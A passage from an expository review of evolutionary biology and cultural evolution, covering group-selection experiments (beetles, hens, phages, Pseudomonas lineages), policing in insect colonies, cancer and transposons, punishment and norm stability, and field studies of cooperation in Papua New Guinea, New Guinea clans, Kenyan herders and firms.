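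He then paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other. The differences in emigration reappeared, but the differences in population size did not, because they had depended on a match between the two selected strains. Breeding only the best individuals of one species could not have preserved that match, since it also depended on the other species.

### Hens in shared cages

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, breeding from the best layers can make this worse, because the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive and succeed partly by harming the others.

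Suppose an aggressive hen lays 20 more eggs a year than a peaceful one but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay five fewer. A breeder who compares individual hens picks her because she lays the most in her cage. But in a cage of nine such hens, each gains 20 eggs and loses 40 because of the others, so each lays 20 fewer than a hen in a peaceful cage. A breeder who compares whole cages picks the peaceful hens instead.

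William Muir, an animal scientist at Purdue University, housed the offspring of each cock together, nine hens to a cage, and selected or rejected each family as a whole for breeding. The yearly death rate fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% by the sixth. This was similar to the rate among unselected hens caged alone, where no other bird could peck them.

Muir also reported that yearly egg production per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237. Most of the gain came from hens living longer, with average survival rising from 169 days to 348. The laying rate of living hens also rose, from about 52 eggs per 100 days to 68.

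The speed is impressive, but the comparison is limited because the unselected hens lived in a different kind of cage. Muir's main comparison also did not include a line kept in shared cages and bred from the best individual layers. His groups were families, so biologists can equally well describe the result as kin selection.

### Viruses that spare their hosts

Unlike Wade and Muir, who measured groups and chose among them, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues did not select groups in an experiment they published in 2006. They put the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that kills it, into 192 small wells on two plates. At regular intervals they transferred the contents to fresh plates and moved some bacteria and viruses between wells. Migrants could reach only neighbouring wells in one treatment and any well in the other.

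The viruses evolved two strategies, called "rapacious" and "prudent". When both types shared a well, selection favoured the rapacious viruses, as it favours greedier consumers in Parvinen and Dieckmann's harvesting model. But prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had a well to themselves. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was local, and rapacious ones evolved when migrants could reach any well.

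In a follow-up, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, Vouk, Stewart and colleagues (2010) traced the greedy strategy to mutations at a single location in the virus's DNA. These mutations were more common when migration was unrestricted.

Local migration favors prudent parasites because it concentrates the damage that greedy ones do, even though Akdeniz and van Veelen found that local competition makes cooperation harder to evolve. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes how greedy parasites use up the hosts around them until most infected hosts have only other infected hosts nearby. If the parasites cannot travel far, the greedy ones run out of new hosts, while prudent ones still have healthy hosts within reach. Long-distance migration lets greedy parasites leave the area they have exhausted. It also mixes them with prudent parasites,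 which gives them more chances to outcompete the prudent ones inside a well.

Local spread does not always favour restraint. Leggett, Wild and colleagues point out in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* that local spread favours low transmission, which can also result from a parasite exploiting its host too fast. They used a virus of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some strains killed quickly when several viruses infected the same cell, which helped them compete there but left them worse at reaching new hosts. The researchers let fast and slow strains compete in 24 sets of 12 wells for about 20 virus generations, and found that conditions typical of a spatially structured population could favour the fast killers. Whether local spread protects hosts therefore depends on how killing speed and transmission are linked in the particular virus.

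### Bacteria that had to keep changing

In the experiments described so far, selection inside groups often worked against the group's good. Paul Rainey's laboratory studied a property that makes little difference to the cell in which it first appears but matters to that cell's descendants. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) spent three years selecting among lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. A lineage here is a chain of populations, each grown from a single colony of the one before.

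In an unshaken vial, this bacterium tends to evolve back and forth between two types. One makes large amounts of cellulose, which holds the cells together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Once a mat forms, mutants that live in it without making cellulose have an advantage. When those mutants start a new vial by themselves, they use up the oxygen in the liquid, and cellulose makers gain the advantage again.

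The researchers required each lineage to keep switching between two types. They started a vial with one type, waited six days for the switch away from making cellulose or three days for the switch back, and then looked for colonies of the other type. They used one such colony to start the next vial. If there were none, the lineage was extinct, and they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. They ran four sets of eight lineages, starting each set from a single genotype. Lineages differed in how often they went extinct.

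One set died out at the 48th switch despite this selection. In two others, lineages with defective DNA repair took over. Their mutation rates were 300 and 350 times normal across the genome, which made the required switch more likely but also caused many other errors. The remaining set evolved a more precise solution.

Its lineages at first switched through mutations in many different genes. Some of these mutations prevented further switching. For example, a mutation can stop a cell from making cellulose by destroying the machinery that makes it, but the cell's descendants may then be unable to start again. Over time, one regulatory gene came to account for 59% of the switches in this set, and most of its mutations added or removed copies of the same seven-letter stretch of DNA.

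Cells read a gene's letters in threes, so seven extra letters shift the reading of everything after them. This shift disables this gene, and disabling it turns cellulose production on. Removing the seven letters turns production off again. So does adding two more copies of them, because the total is then 21 extra letters, a multiple of three. Repeated stretches also make errors more likely, because the two strands of DNA can separate and rejoin one repeat out of place. Each extra copy therefore tends to make the next switch more likely. With five extra copies, this kind of error was more than 10,000 times as common in the gene as in the original strain, while the mutation rate in the rest of the genome stayed about the same.

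As these mutations spread, the share of lineages that failed at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. The mutable gene also had a benefit the researchers had not expected. Lineages that switched by changing the number of copies were more than three times as likely to pick up another mutation during the six-day phase, and some of these mutations improved growth. Switching early probably gave these additional mutations more time to spread.

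### What selection among lineages added

Inside a vial, selection favoured any cell that had switched to the type that did well there, whatever mutation caused the switch. A cell with a mutation that disabled cellulose production could do as well as one that had gained an extra copy of the repeat. At the next switch, however, lineages with a first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive as lineages with any other mutation. Selection among lineages, unlike selection inside the vial, could act on this difference.

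In a second experiment, Barnett and colleagues founded 32 lineages from one strain with a single extra copy. They cut the population size to a thirtieth and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, which was the easiest way to get the type they needed that day. All the lineages that did this failed the next day. Lineages that had instead gained copies took over the experiment, and after ten switches the survivors averaged eight extra copies, with a maximum of 16.

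Selection inside the vials still contributed much of the change. Before the repeats became common, the lineages had accumulated a long series of mutations in and near the regulatory gene. Some weakened the protein it makes, and others compensated by making the gene more active. Each mutation helped the cell at the time. Together they raised the gene's activity 30-fold, which made copying errors in it more likely. Selection among lineages then preserved those whose past mutations happened to make future switching easy.

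So the experiment is strong evidence about traits that help the group later without immediately harming the member, but much weaker evidence about sacrifice. The repeats did not put a cell at a disadvantage in the vial, and because each vial started from a single colony, a lineage could not carry a hidden minority of cheaters from one vial to the next.

The improved lineages still depended on replacement. A lineage with a 10% chance of failure at each switch has about a one in 4,600 chance of getting through 80 switches, and with a 26% chance of failure, the odds are about one in 30 billion. Barnett and colleagues concluded that all four sets would have died out early if surviving lineages had not been allowed to replace those that failed. Some of this benefit came from having spare copies, since even identical lineages would last longer as a set if survivors replaced the ones that failed.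 But replacement could not make the lineages better at switching until they began to differ.

### From the laboratory to nature

Most biologists think the conditions that favour group selection, such as small groups of close relatives and little migration, rarely occur together in nature, according to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. The experimenters deliberately created most of these conditions. Wade started populations with 16 beetles, Muir accepted or rejected whole families, and Barnett and colleagues restarted each vial from one colony.

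Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived, but they think some disease-causing bacteria live under similar conditions. A few cells start each new infection, and the immune system destroys lineages that cannot change their surface in time. Many such bacteria have highly mutable genes built from short repeats, like the one that evolved in the laboratory. This resemblance makes it plausible that selection among lineages shaped these bacteria, though it cannot show how strong that selection was.

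Field studies can measure selection without imposing it. In one that Goodnight describes, jewelweed plants, a kind of wild flower, affected each other's success only within about 25 centimetres. When success was measured by the number of self-pollinating flowers, selection favoured larger plants but also, about equally strongly, those with smaller neighbours. Such studies measure selection during one generation. Its effect on later generations depends on inheritance, and Goodnight wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet tested this experimentally in nature.

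Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) describes a review, co-authored by Wade, that screened nearly 3,000 articles and found 280 with direct evidence of selection at more than one level. One hundred of these were field studies, which makes it hard to maintain that group selection never happens outside the laboratory. The review can't show how common or strong group selection is, because it kept only studies that had found it, and its authors acknowledge that studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

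Successful experiments with groups don't show that selecting whole groups was necessary, because breeders of Japanese quail obtained a similar improvement by choosing individual parents. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes how they selected two lines for weight at six weeks while limiting the birds' access to food. In one line, they judged a bird only by its genetic effect on its own weight. In the other, they also counted its estimated effect on its cage-mates' weight.

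After 23 rounds of selection, the first line was no heavier and more of its birds were dying. The second line had gained about half a gram per round, or 12 grams in total, although the estimate is imprecise. The breeders counted harm to cage-mates against the bird that caused it, so they did not need to keep or reject whole cages. This was possible because they had records of every bird and controlled which ones bred. In a group without a breeder, the members would have to penalise harmful behaviour themselves.

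## Enforcement and reciprocity inside the group

A group without rivals can keep a group-survival goal that disadvantages the members who hold it if something inside the group removes that disadvantage. When members meet in random pairs and a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, cooperators always end up c behind defectors. Kinship, repeated dealings and reputation can close this gap by directing more of the benefit to cooperators, as can punishment and policing, which make defection less rewarding.

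### Sending the benefit back to cooperators

If a fraction r of meetings are reserved for members of the same type, as happens when relatives live together, a cooperator receives rb more than a defector. Cooperators then do better if rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule again, and no group has to replace another.

Preferential help among cooperators fails to sustain cooperation when they cannot direct the benefit to one another, as when a whole society shares it. If cooperators recognise each other by some sign, a defector that carries the sign gets help without giving any. Relatives who stay together also compete with one another for food and space, which cancels part of what they gain by helping.

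Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation between strangers. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 2, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. A reciprocator cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose pairs play ten rounds on average. Two reciprocators then average 30 points each, while a defector who meets a reciprocator averages only 22, because it gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later one. In general, defecting against a reciprocator scores worse than reciprocating only if the chance of another round exceeds c/b, which is one half in this game.

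Defection is stable here too. A lone reciprocator among defectors averages 19 points while the defectors average 20, so reciprocators spread only once they make up more than a ninth of the population. As with Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliators, drift can replace reciprocators with members who never retaliate, and defectors can then exploit those members.

Reciprocity is also harder to sustain in larger groups, because a reciprocator who stops contributing to a shared good hurts everyone in the group. If 90% of a population are reciprocators, a reciprocator in a randomly formed pair has a 90% chance of being matched with another, but in a randomly formed group of 20, the other 19 are all reciprocators only about 14% of the time. Cooperation rarely lasts if reciprocators stop as soon as anyone defects, but if they tolerate a few defectors, those few benefit without contributing.

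Some field evidence suggests that repeated dealings matter in small communities. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016) compared camps of Agta hunter-gatherers in the Philippines and found more reciprocal sharing in camps whose membership changed less.

When cooperation depends on reputation, third parties reward those who help. Suppose each member has one chance to help and needs help once, and members refuse to help known defectors. Let b be the benefit of receiving help, c the cost of giving it, and q the probability that a potential helper knows a member's record. A cooperator gains b − c and a defector expects (1 − q)b, so cooperating is better if qb > c. This works only if others can see members' actions and the records are mostly accurate. Mistakes can spread, since someone who rightly refuses to help a defector may look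 like a defector to a person who saw only the refusal.

### Policing in insect colonies

Workers in many species of ants, bees and wasps have functional ovaries but do not lay eggs. For a long time the usual explanation was kin selection, since workers raise their mother's young. But in many species the queen or other workers also destroy eggs that workers lay, so a worker gains little by laying.

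Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the two explanations in nine wasp species and the honeybee. They counted policing as 98% effective, for example, if a worker's egg was 98% less likely to survive than a queen's egg. The table shows five of the ten species.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
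|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across the ten species, the effectiveness of policing predicted workers' restraint very well in colonies with a queen. More closely related workers laid more eggs in these colonies, the opposite of what would be expected if kinship alone restrained them. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, more closely related workers did lay fewer eggs. *When Resistance Is Useless*, an earlier theoretical paper, calls restraint in response to policing "acquiescence" and uses models to confirm that individuals should be less tempted to act selfishly once a policing system is in place.

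Workers may gain genetically from policing. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. By the usual measure, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons and only about 0.15 to another worker's sons, so she passes on more of her genes if she destroys the other worker's eggs. In the paper wasp, a worker's relatedness to another worker's sons is about 0.375, and policing is much weaker.

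Policing may also make the colony more productive, because workers who lay eggs do less work. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes evidence that efficiency matters as well as relatedness. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that *Camponotus floridanus* workers ignore one another's eggs in young colonies and destroy them in large ones, although relatedness stays the same, so relatedness cannot be the whole explanation in this species either.

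Insect policing is good evidence that enforcement can hold back cheaters inside a group, but much weaker evidence that enforcement can evolve without competition between groups, because these colonies compete with each other. If policing makes a colony more productive, the colony sends out more young queens and males than its neighbours do, so selection between groups favours policing.

### Cancer and selfish DNA

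The cells of a body descend from a single fertilised egg, so they start out almost genetically identical. A skin cell that stops dividing loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because the body's sperm or egg cells carry the same genes. But mutations make cells differ, and a cell that keeps dividing when it should stop leaves more descendants within the body. If those descendants double in number every 100 days, they reach a billion cells, or about a gram of tumour, in a little over eight years.

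Bodies police their cells in several ways. Cells repair damaged DNA, and badly damaged cells stop dividing or kill themselves. Immune cells destroy some of the abnormal cells that remain. Cancer develops when a line of cells gets past these defences, often because mutations have disabled genes that the defences need. About half of human tumours have a mutation in *TP53*, a gene that helps to trigger the death of damaged cells. Selection inside the body favours these mutant cells even though they usually die when the body dies.

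A body's defences against cancer often work for decades, during which no other body needs to replace it. But they exist because bodies with poor defences tended to die younger and leave fewer offspring. Elephants have far more cells that could become cancerous than humans do, and they carry about 20 copies of the tumour-suppressor gene *TP53* per set of chromosomes, while humans carry one. Most cancers strike late in life, when selection among bodies is weak because few offspring are still to come.

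Conflict can also arise among stretches of DNA. Transposons are pieces of DNA that copy themselves to new places in a genome, usually harming the host. In *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution*, Davies, Ågren and Foster (2026) modelled how their copying rate, u, evolves. If a transposon copies only itself, it gains 1 from each extra copy. The copy harms the host by about u per generation, but the transposon shares that harm for only about two generations, because sexual reproduction then separates it from its copy. Selection therefore favours faster copying whenever 2u is less than 1, or u is below 50%. Typical rates are far lower, between 0.001% and 0.1%, so in the simulations copying sped up until the hosts died out.

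Some transposons share their copying machinery with others of the same family. If a genome contains 50 of them, each gets only a fiftieth of the benefit from the machinery it produces, and selection stops favoring faster copying once the rate reaches about 1%. Sharing undermines the production of a public good, which protects the host in this case because the transposons use the shared machinery to exploit it.

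For transposons that copy only themselves, Davies and colleagues found that active suppression by the host reliably prevented extinction, while neither greater harm to the host nor parasites of the transposons did. A host gene that suppresses transposons benefits its own bearer, so it can spread within a single host population that has no rivals. But each host also contains a group of transposons, and these groups compete constantly.

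### Who pays for punishment

Punishment can make cooperation worthwhile even among unrelated members. If defecting saves a member 1 but brings a penalty of 2, the member does better by cooperating. But punishers usually give something up to impose the penalty, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows, so a member who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others does best. As such members spread, punishers become rare and defectors return, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishment may increase at first if it brings the punisher a private gain, but that it cannot become more than moderately common.

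The second-order problem is often easier to solve than the original one. Suppose that in a group of 100, cooperating lowers an individual's fitness by 1 unit and punishing lowers it by 0.05 units per defector. Punishing then lowers fitness by 2 units when there are 40 defectors but by only 0.05 when there is one, while cooperating lowers it by 1 in both cases. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) bases an explanation of human cooperation on this difference. Once defectors are rare, selection inside the group hardly opposes punishers, so fairly weak selection between groups can preserve them. Without competition between groups, even a small disadvantage eventually matters, and when there are no defectors at all, the readiness to punish can be lost through random drift.

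Another solution, which the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson analysed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), is to punish members who fail to punish. Failing to punish then counts as breaking the norm, like any other offence. The argument applies whether or not the norm is useful, as "(or anything else)" in the title indicates.

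### Two stable norms

In a hypothetical village, every member starts with 10 units of grain. Under a canal norm, each follower gives up 2 units' worth of work, which adds 5 units to a pool that the whole village shares. Under a burning norm, each follower burns 1 unit in a ceremony that benefits nobody. Followers of each norm penalise everyone who does not follow it. The penalty is 4 units times the share of the village that holds the norm, and for simplicity, followers lose nothing by imposing it.

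If a share x of the village follows the canal norm and the rest follow the burning norm, a canal follower gets 10 + 5x − 2 − 4(1 − x). A burning follower gets 10 + 5x − 1 − 4x.

| Share following the canal norm | Payoff for following the canal norm | Payoff for following the burning norm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 10 |
| 80% | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| 62.5% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 0% | 4 | 9 |

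Both norms are stable because a member who abandons the local norm does worse. In a village where everyone maintains the canal, switching to burning grain lowers a member's payoff from 13 to 10. In a village where everyone burns grain, switching to canal work lowers it from 9 to 4. A selfish member who follows neither norm gets 11 in the first village and 6 in the second, which is also less than they would get by following the local norm.

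The canal's benefit, 5x, appears in both formulas, so it doesn't affect which norm spreads inside the village. Only the burden on each follower and the penalties matter. The canal norm is more burdensome to follow, so it needs a majority of more than 62.5% to spread. The same reasoning applies to seriously harmful norms. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives female genital cutting as an example of a harmful practice that punishment and reputation can stabilise. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* presents a model in which harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones.

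Competition between villages could determine which norm spreads. If canal villages founded new villages just 1% more often per generation than burning villages did, they would rise from 10% of all villages to 90% in about 440 generations. Such weak competition is enough because it only has to favour one of two stable states over the other, as in one version of Alexiou and Cooney's model. Boyd and Richerson set out this idea in 1990. The competition need not be violent, since villagers might also copy a richer neighbouring village or move to it.

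Enforcement also keeps villages different when people move between them. If newcomers who follow the burning norm make up a fifth of a canal village, they get 9.8 while the canal followers get 11.2, so the newcomers do better to adopt the local norm. Defectors who arrived in the same numbers and went unpunished would spread. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* argues more broadly that punishment and social learning can preserve differences between groups despite levels of migration that would erase genetic differences.

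A lone village can therefore keep its canal norm without rivals. But if a crisis pushes support below 62.5%, the burning norm takes over, and no pressure inside the village restores the canal norm. The villagers might still compare 13 with 9 and agree to switch back, but enough of them would have to switch together, because the first few to switch alone would lose.

In early twentieth-century China, many families joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. This removed the penalty for being the first to stop. There was still some rivalry between groups, though, since some reformers argued that the custom made China look weak and ridiculous to foreign powers.

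### Where enforcement comes from

On one view, people are ready to enforce norms because groups competed in the past. Groups with effective enforcement and useful norms outlasted or absorbed others, or others imitated them. If that is right, a group might keep its enforcement long after its last rival disappeared, but a group that started without enforcement could not count on developing it without rivals.

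Experiments are consistent with this view but do not establish it. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished defectors in their group more when groups competed, but did not punish cooperators more. However, someone who cares only about personal gain might behave the same way, because a defector does more damage when the group has a contest to win. Competition may also encourage cooperation at a lower cost than punishment in such games. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports an experiment in which competition between groups raised average earnings, whereas punishment usually lowers them because it costs more than the extra cooperation brings in.

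The opposing view is that punishers act in their own interest. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, including Tooby, the critic of group selection, simulated groups of 5 to 25 agents over 10,000 generations in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015). An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave every member of its group between 0.2 and 1 point. An agent that punished a free rider lost 1 point, and the free rider lost 0.9. Agents remembered who had punished them, and from then on they cooperated whenever their punisher was in their group. All agents competed with one another to become parents of the next generation, regardless of group.

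Punishment evolved because it changed later behaviour. With a benefit of 0.8, a punisher recovers its loss after two rounds in which the target cooperates because of the punishment. In one run with groups of five, agents came to punish about 20% of the free riding they saw and cooperated about 90% of the time without being forced to. In a group of 25 where each agent punishes 10% of the time, a free rider still has about a 92% chance of being punished by at least one of the others. When agents could not remember who had punished them, punishment fell almost to zero and cooperation fell too.

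This shows that self-interest can produce enforcement in principle, but the agents had limited options. They could not punish cooperators, so the model left out the harmful norms that worry Boyd and Richerson. They also could not evolve to ignore punishment. In the run with groups of five, an agent that ignored punishment would save 0.2 per round but lose about 0.72 in penalties, so it would do badly at first. But punishing such agents would bring no return, and the simulations cannot show how long others would keep punishing them.

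People can also set up enforcement deliberately, by appointing guards or judges. Self-interest and foresight do not guarantee useful norms, since an elite may enforce rules that enrich it but weaken the group. Enforcers strong enough to punish defectors may also be strong enough to rob everyone else. In *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023) show that a reputation system can let enforcers punish other enforcers who fail to do their job. These checks inside one society take the place of rivalry between societies, but they work only while the enforcers' reputations are accurate.

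### Why reciprocity needed competition in one set of models

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) sought to explain why people cooperate even with partners they will never meet again. One common explanation is that human psychology evolved in small groups where most dealings were repeated. Another is that cooperative groups outcompete selfish ones. The researchers compared repeated dealings and competition between groups, separately and together.

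In their model, two players each have one unit. The first can transfer any part of it to the second, who receives double the amount and can then do the same in return. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's latest transfer. "Escalating" reciprocators give a little more than they received, so a pair of them ends up transferring everything. "De-escalating" reciprocators give a little less, so a pair of them ends up transferring nothing. "Ambiguous" reciprocators give more than they received when the transfer was low and less when it was high, so a pair of them settles on an intermediate amount.

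A calculation shows why ambiguous reciprocity is dangerous. Suppose everyone is a strict escalator, who gives 20% to a partner who gave nothing and 100% to a partner who gave everything. All transfers reach 100%, and each player gets 2 per interaction. A mutant also gives 20% to a partner who gave nothing, but only 90% to one who gave everything. In the long run, the mutant transfers about 77% and its partner about 82%. The mutant gets 1.86 per interaction, which is less than 2, so it cannot invade.

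Lenient escalators give 80% even to a partner who gave nothing. If everyone is a lenient escalator, a mutant that responds to a full transfer with 90% instead of 100% ends up giving about 90% and receiving about 98% of its partner's unit, doubled. Its payoff is 2.06, so it spreads. Before the mutant arrives, strict and lenient escalators behave identically because everyone transfers everything. Selection therefore barely favors either type, and the population can drift from strict to lenient.

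In Efferson and colleagues' simulations of 40 groups of 24 members, escalating strategies invaded and then drifted, ambiguous strategies invaded the escalating ones, and de-escalating strategies replaced the ambiguous ones. Cooperation lasted only if the modellers excluded ambiguous strategies. Raising the number of interactions per pair from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, and quadrupling transfers instead of doubling them did not sustain cooperation either.

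Competition between groups, with each pair interacting only once, also usually failed. The researchers paired up the groups, and a group with more resources was more likely to beat and replace its opponent. Cooperation evolved only if three conditions held together:

- No more than 8 of the 24 members migrated each generation. With 16 migrants, groups became too similar.
- The richer group won very reliably.
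- Migration happened before members played the game. If it happened afterwards, migrants carried the gains from cooperation to other groups before the groups competed.

Competition was also less effective when groups stayed in place, because cooperative groups then often faced their own descendants, as in Akdeniz and van Veelen's model.

When repeated dealings and competition between groups operated together, members often evolved to cooperate with their own group in conditions where neither mechanism worked alone. Cooperation then exceeded the sum of the two separate effects, so the researchers call it "super-additive". Repeated dealings made cooperation beneficial inside a group, and competition removed groups in which ambiguous reciprocity had begun to lower payoffs. Differences between groups could be small, at about 4–7% of the total variation in strategies. The combination did not always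 succeed, but it worked in a much wider range of the 936 simulated set-ups than either mechanism alone. The effect also held when players could make mistakes.

Members treated outsiders differently. With their own group they opened generously and escalated. With other groups they opened with little and de-escalated.

These results seriously challenge the claim that repeated dealings alone can sustain cooperation, but they do not cover every kind of enforcement. The players met in pairs, could punish only by giving less, and did not know how a partner had treated others. A group with courts or reliable reputations might prevent the drift that ruined cooperation here.

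### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues ran a one-round version of the game with adults from two farming groups, the Perepka and the Ngenika, in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, where state institutions have relatively little reach. The two groups lived about 30 km apart and knew of each other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them.

Each player received five kina, about half a high daily wage for informal work. The first player could send any whole number of kina, which the experimenter doubled. Before learning the amount, the second player stated what to return for each of the six possible transfers, and the experimenter doubled the return too. Players knew their partner's group but not the partner's identity. Some pairs came from the same group and others from different groups, with 34 to 37 people in each role for each kind of pairing.

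First players sent much more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Second players returned more to any partner who had sent them more, but they escalated with their own group and de-escalated with outsiders. Of the study's three scenarios, only the one combining repeated dealings with group competition reliably predicted this pattern. Other researchers have since run a version of the study with AI language models as players.

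The match is informative because the prediction covered how people respond to each possible transfer as well as their overall generosity. But it comes from two neighbouring groups and cannot show how the behaviour arose. People who learned in childhood to trust their own community and be careful with strangers might respond the same way, whatever their ancestors' groups had competed over.

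## Rivalry between human societies and the effect of its decline

In cultural group selection, norms and institutions spread because the societies that have them last longer, grow faster or attract more imitators than others. It can work where genetic group selection fails, because migration erases differences in customs less easily than differences in genes.

Conquest is the most violent way for a society to spread its norms. One society defeats another and takes its land, and the losers flee or join the winners. Captives of the Comanche and their children became Comanche within a generation or two, so a culture can disappear even though many of its people survive. A society can also spread its norms by growing faster. In the twentieth-century United States, some Protestant churches gained on others mainly because their members had more children, and less because of conversions.

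Practices can spread from one society to another by imitation, without war or higher birth rates. By 1900, German firms that worked closely with university chemists dominated the world market for synthetic dyes. Companies, universities and governments in Britain and America later copied the German research laboratory on a large scale.

People can copy only what they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of fishing gangs that notice antennas on their neighbours' boats and start using radios. Outsiders cannot see a gang's bookkeeping system, so a good one may spread only because gangs without one tend to fail. Imitators may also copy the wrong traits. Carlos Santana, Michael Weisberg and colleagues argued in 2016 that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, and that cultural group selection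 may not explain which ones. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on the blog Nothing Human, suggests that countries copying Britain's success in the nineteenth century took up suits, football and grass lawns along with everything else.

### Clan extinction in New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out to estimate how fast the first route could work. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared each 25-year generation, typically because a clan lost a war and its members scattered to relatives in other clans. Across the peoples in the sample, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%.

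For a simple estimate of what such extinction rates allow, suppose that clans with a useful norm never die out, clans without it die out at the rate shown, and the surviving clans split to replace those lost.

| Clans without the norm that die out per generation | Time for the norm to spread from 10% to 90% of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | about 6,800 years |
| 16.7% | about 600 years |
| 31.3% | about 290 years |

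If clans with the norm also die out, but half as often, the norm would take about 1,150 years to spread at the median rate, instead of 600. Soltis and colleagues' own estimate was 500 to 1,000 years. Change at this pace could have shaped societies since farming began, but it is far too slow to explain customs that change within a lifetime or to save a society whose norms are failing now.

The figures also concern clans, which are small groups. Peter Turchin points out in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that whole language groups on the island rarely die out, which is why it still has more than 1,000 languages. War was intense, and by one estimate it killed 35% of Mae Enga men, but clans mostly fought other clans that shared their language. Turchin attributes this to the mountains and forests, which kept wars local. On the open Eurasian steppe, single languages repeatedly spread over thousands of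 kilometres and replaced others. He concludes that New Guinea's wars did little to select for larger and more complex societies. The Price equation implies that killing between groups, however widespread, does not select for a trait if the groups are alike in it.

### Whom Kenyan herders think they should help

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, measured how much competing groups differ. They studied four herding peoples in northern Kenya, the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, who compete for pasture and water and raid one another's livestock. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about how one should behave, on subjects such as theft, family life and raiding. From the answers they calculated the share of total variation that lies between two groups, which is V_b/V in the Price equation.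 This share determines how large a benefit a shared good must bring for cooperators to gain.

| Groups compared | Variation between them | Benefit must exceed this multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clans or territorial sections of one people | 0.2% to 5.8% | 500 to 17 |
| Different peoples | 8.7% to 21.5% | 11.5 to 4.7 |

Genetic differences are much smaller. A survey of 27 neighbouring peoples in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that differences between any two of them accounted for at most 0.2% of genetic variation. For selection between peoples to favour a gene that harms its carriers, the benefit to the group would again have to be at least 500 times the harm. Such selection could therefore favour a moderately useful custom that puts its followers at a disadvantage, but hardly ever a gene with the same effects.

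If such selection shaped norms of cooperation, people should feel more obliged to help strangers from culturally similar groups than strangers from culturally different ones. Handley and Mathew tested this with 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing animals. The stranger belonged to the character's clan, to another clan of the same people, or to another people, and respondents said whether the character had acted rightly. When the cultural difference between the two groups rose from 5% to 15%, the predicted chance that a respondent would endorse cooperation fell by almost half. Geographic distance had no significant effect.

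That last result is weakened by the correlation of 0.93 between distance and cultural difference, which leaves little information in the data for separating the two. Handley and Mathew respond that differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best, even though they were the norm differences least correlated with distance, at 0.63.

Handley and Mathew also consider whether people simply adopt norms that benefit them. If so, they reason, the Turkana's ban on raiding each other would extend to their neighbours, since raiding causes about half of all deaths among adult men in one Turkana area. Elders there periodically try to negotiate peace with other peoples, but the ban covers only the Turkana, who number nearly a million. This pattern could also arise because nobody can punish a Turkana for breaking a peace with the Samburu. The Rendille are an exception to the main result. They endorsed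 helping the Samburu more often than helping other Rendille clans, probably because they are few and need their stronger neighbours' friendship, so deliberate diplomacy can evidently produce a norm of helping outsiders.

The study recorded what people said was right at a single point in time. Its findings are consistent with groups having replaced or imitated one another in the past, but it did not observe either process.

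### Rival firms and trusting workers

Firms fail much more often than societies do, which makes selection among them easier to study. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, asked whether workers in competitive industries are more trusting. They started with 614 American workers and measured competition as the share of an industry's sales made by firms outside its 50 largest. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, about 1.9 percentage points more workers said most people can be trusted.

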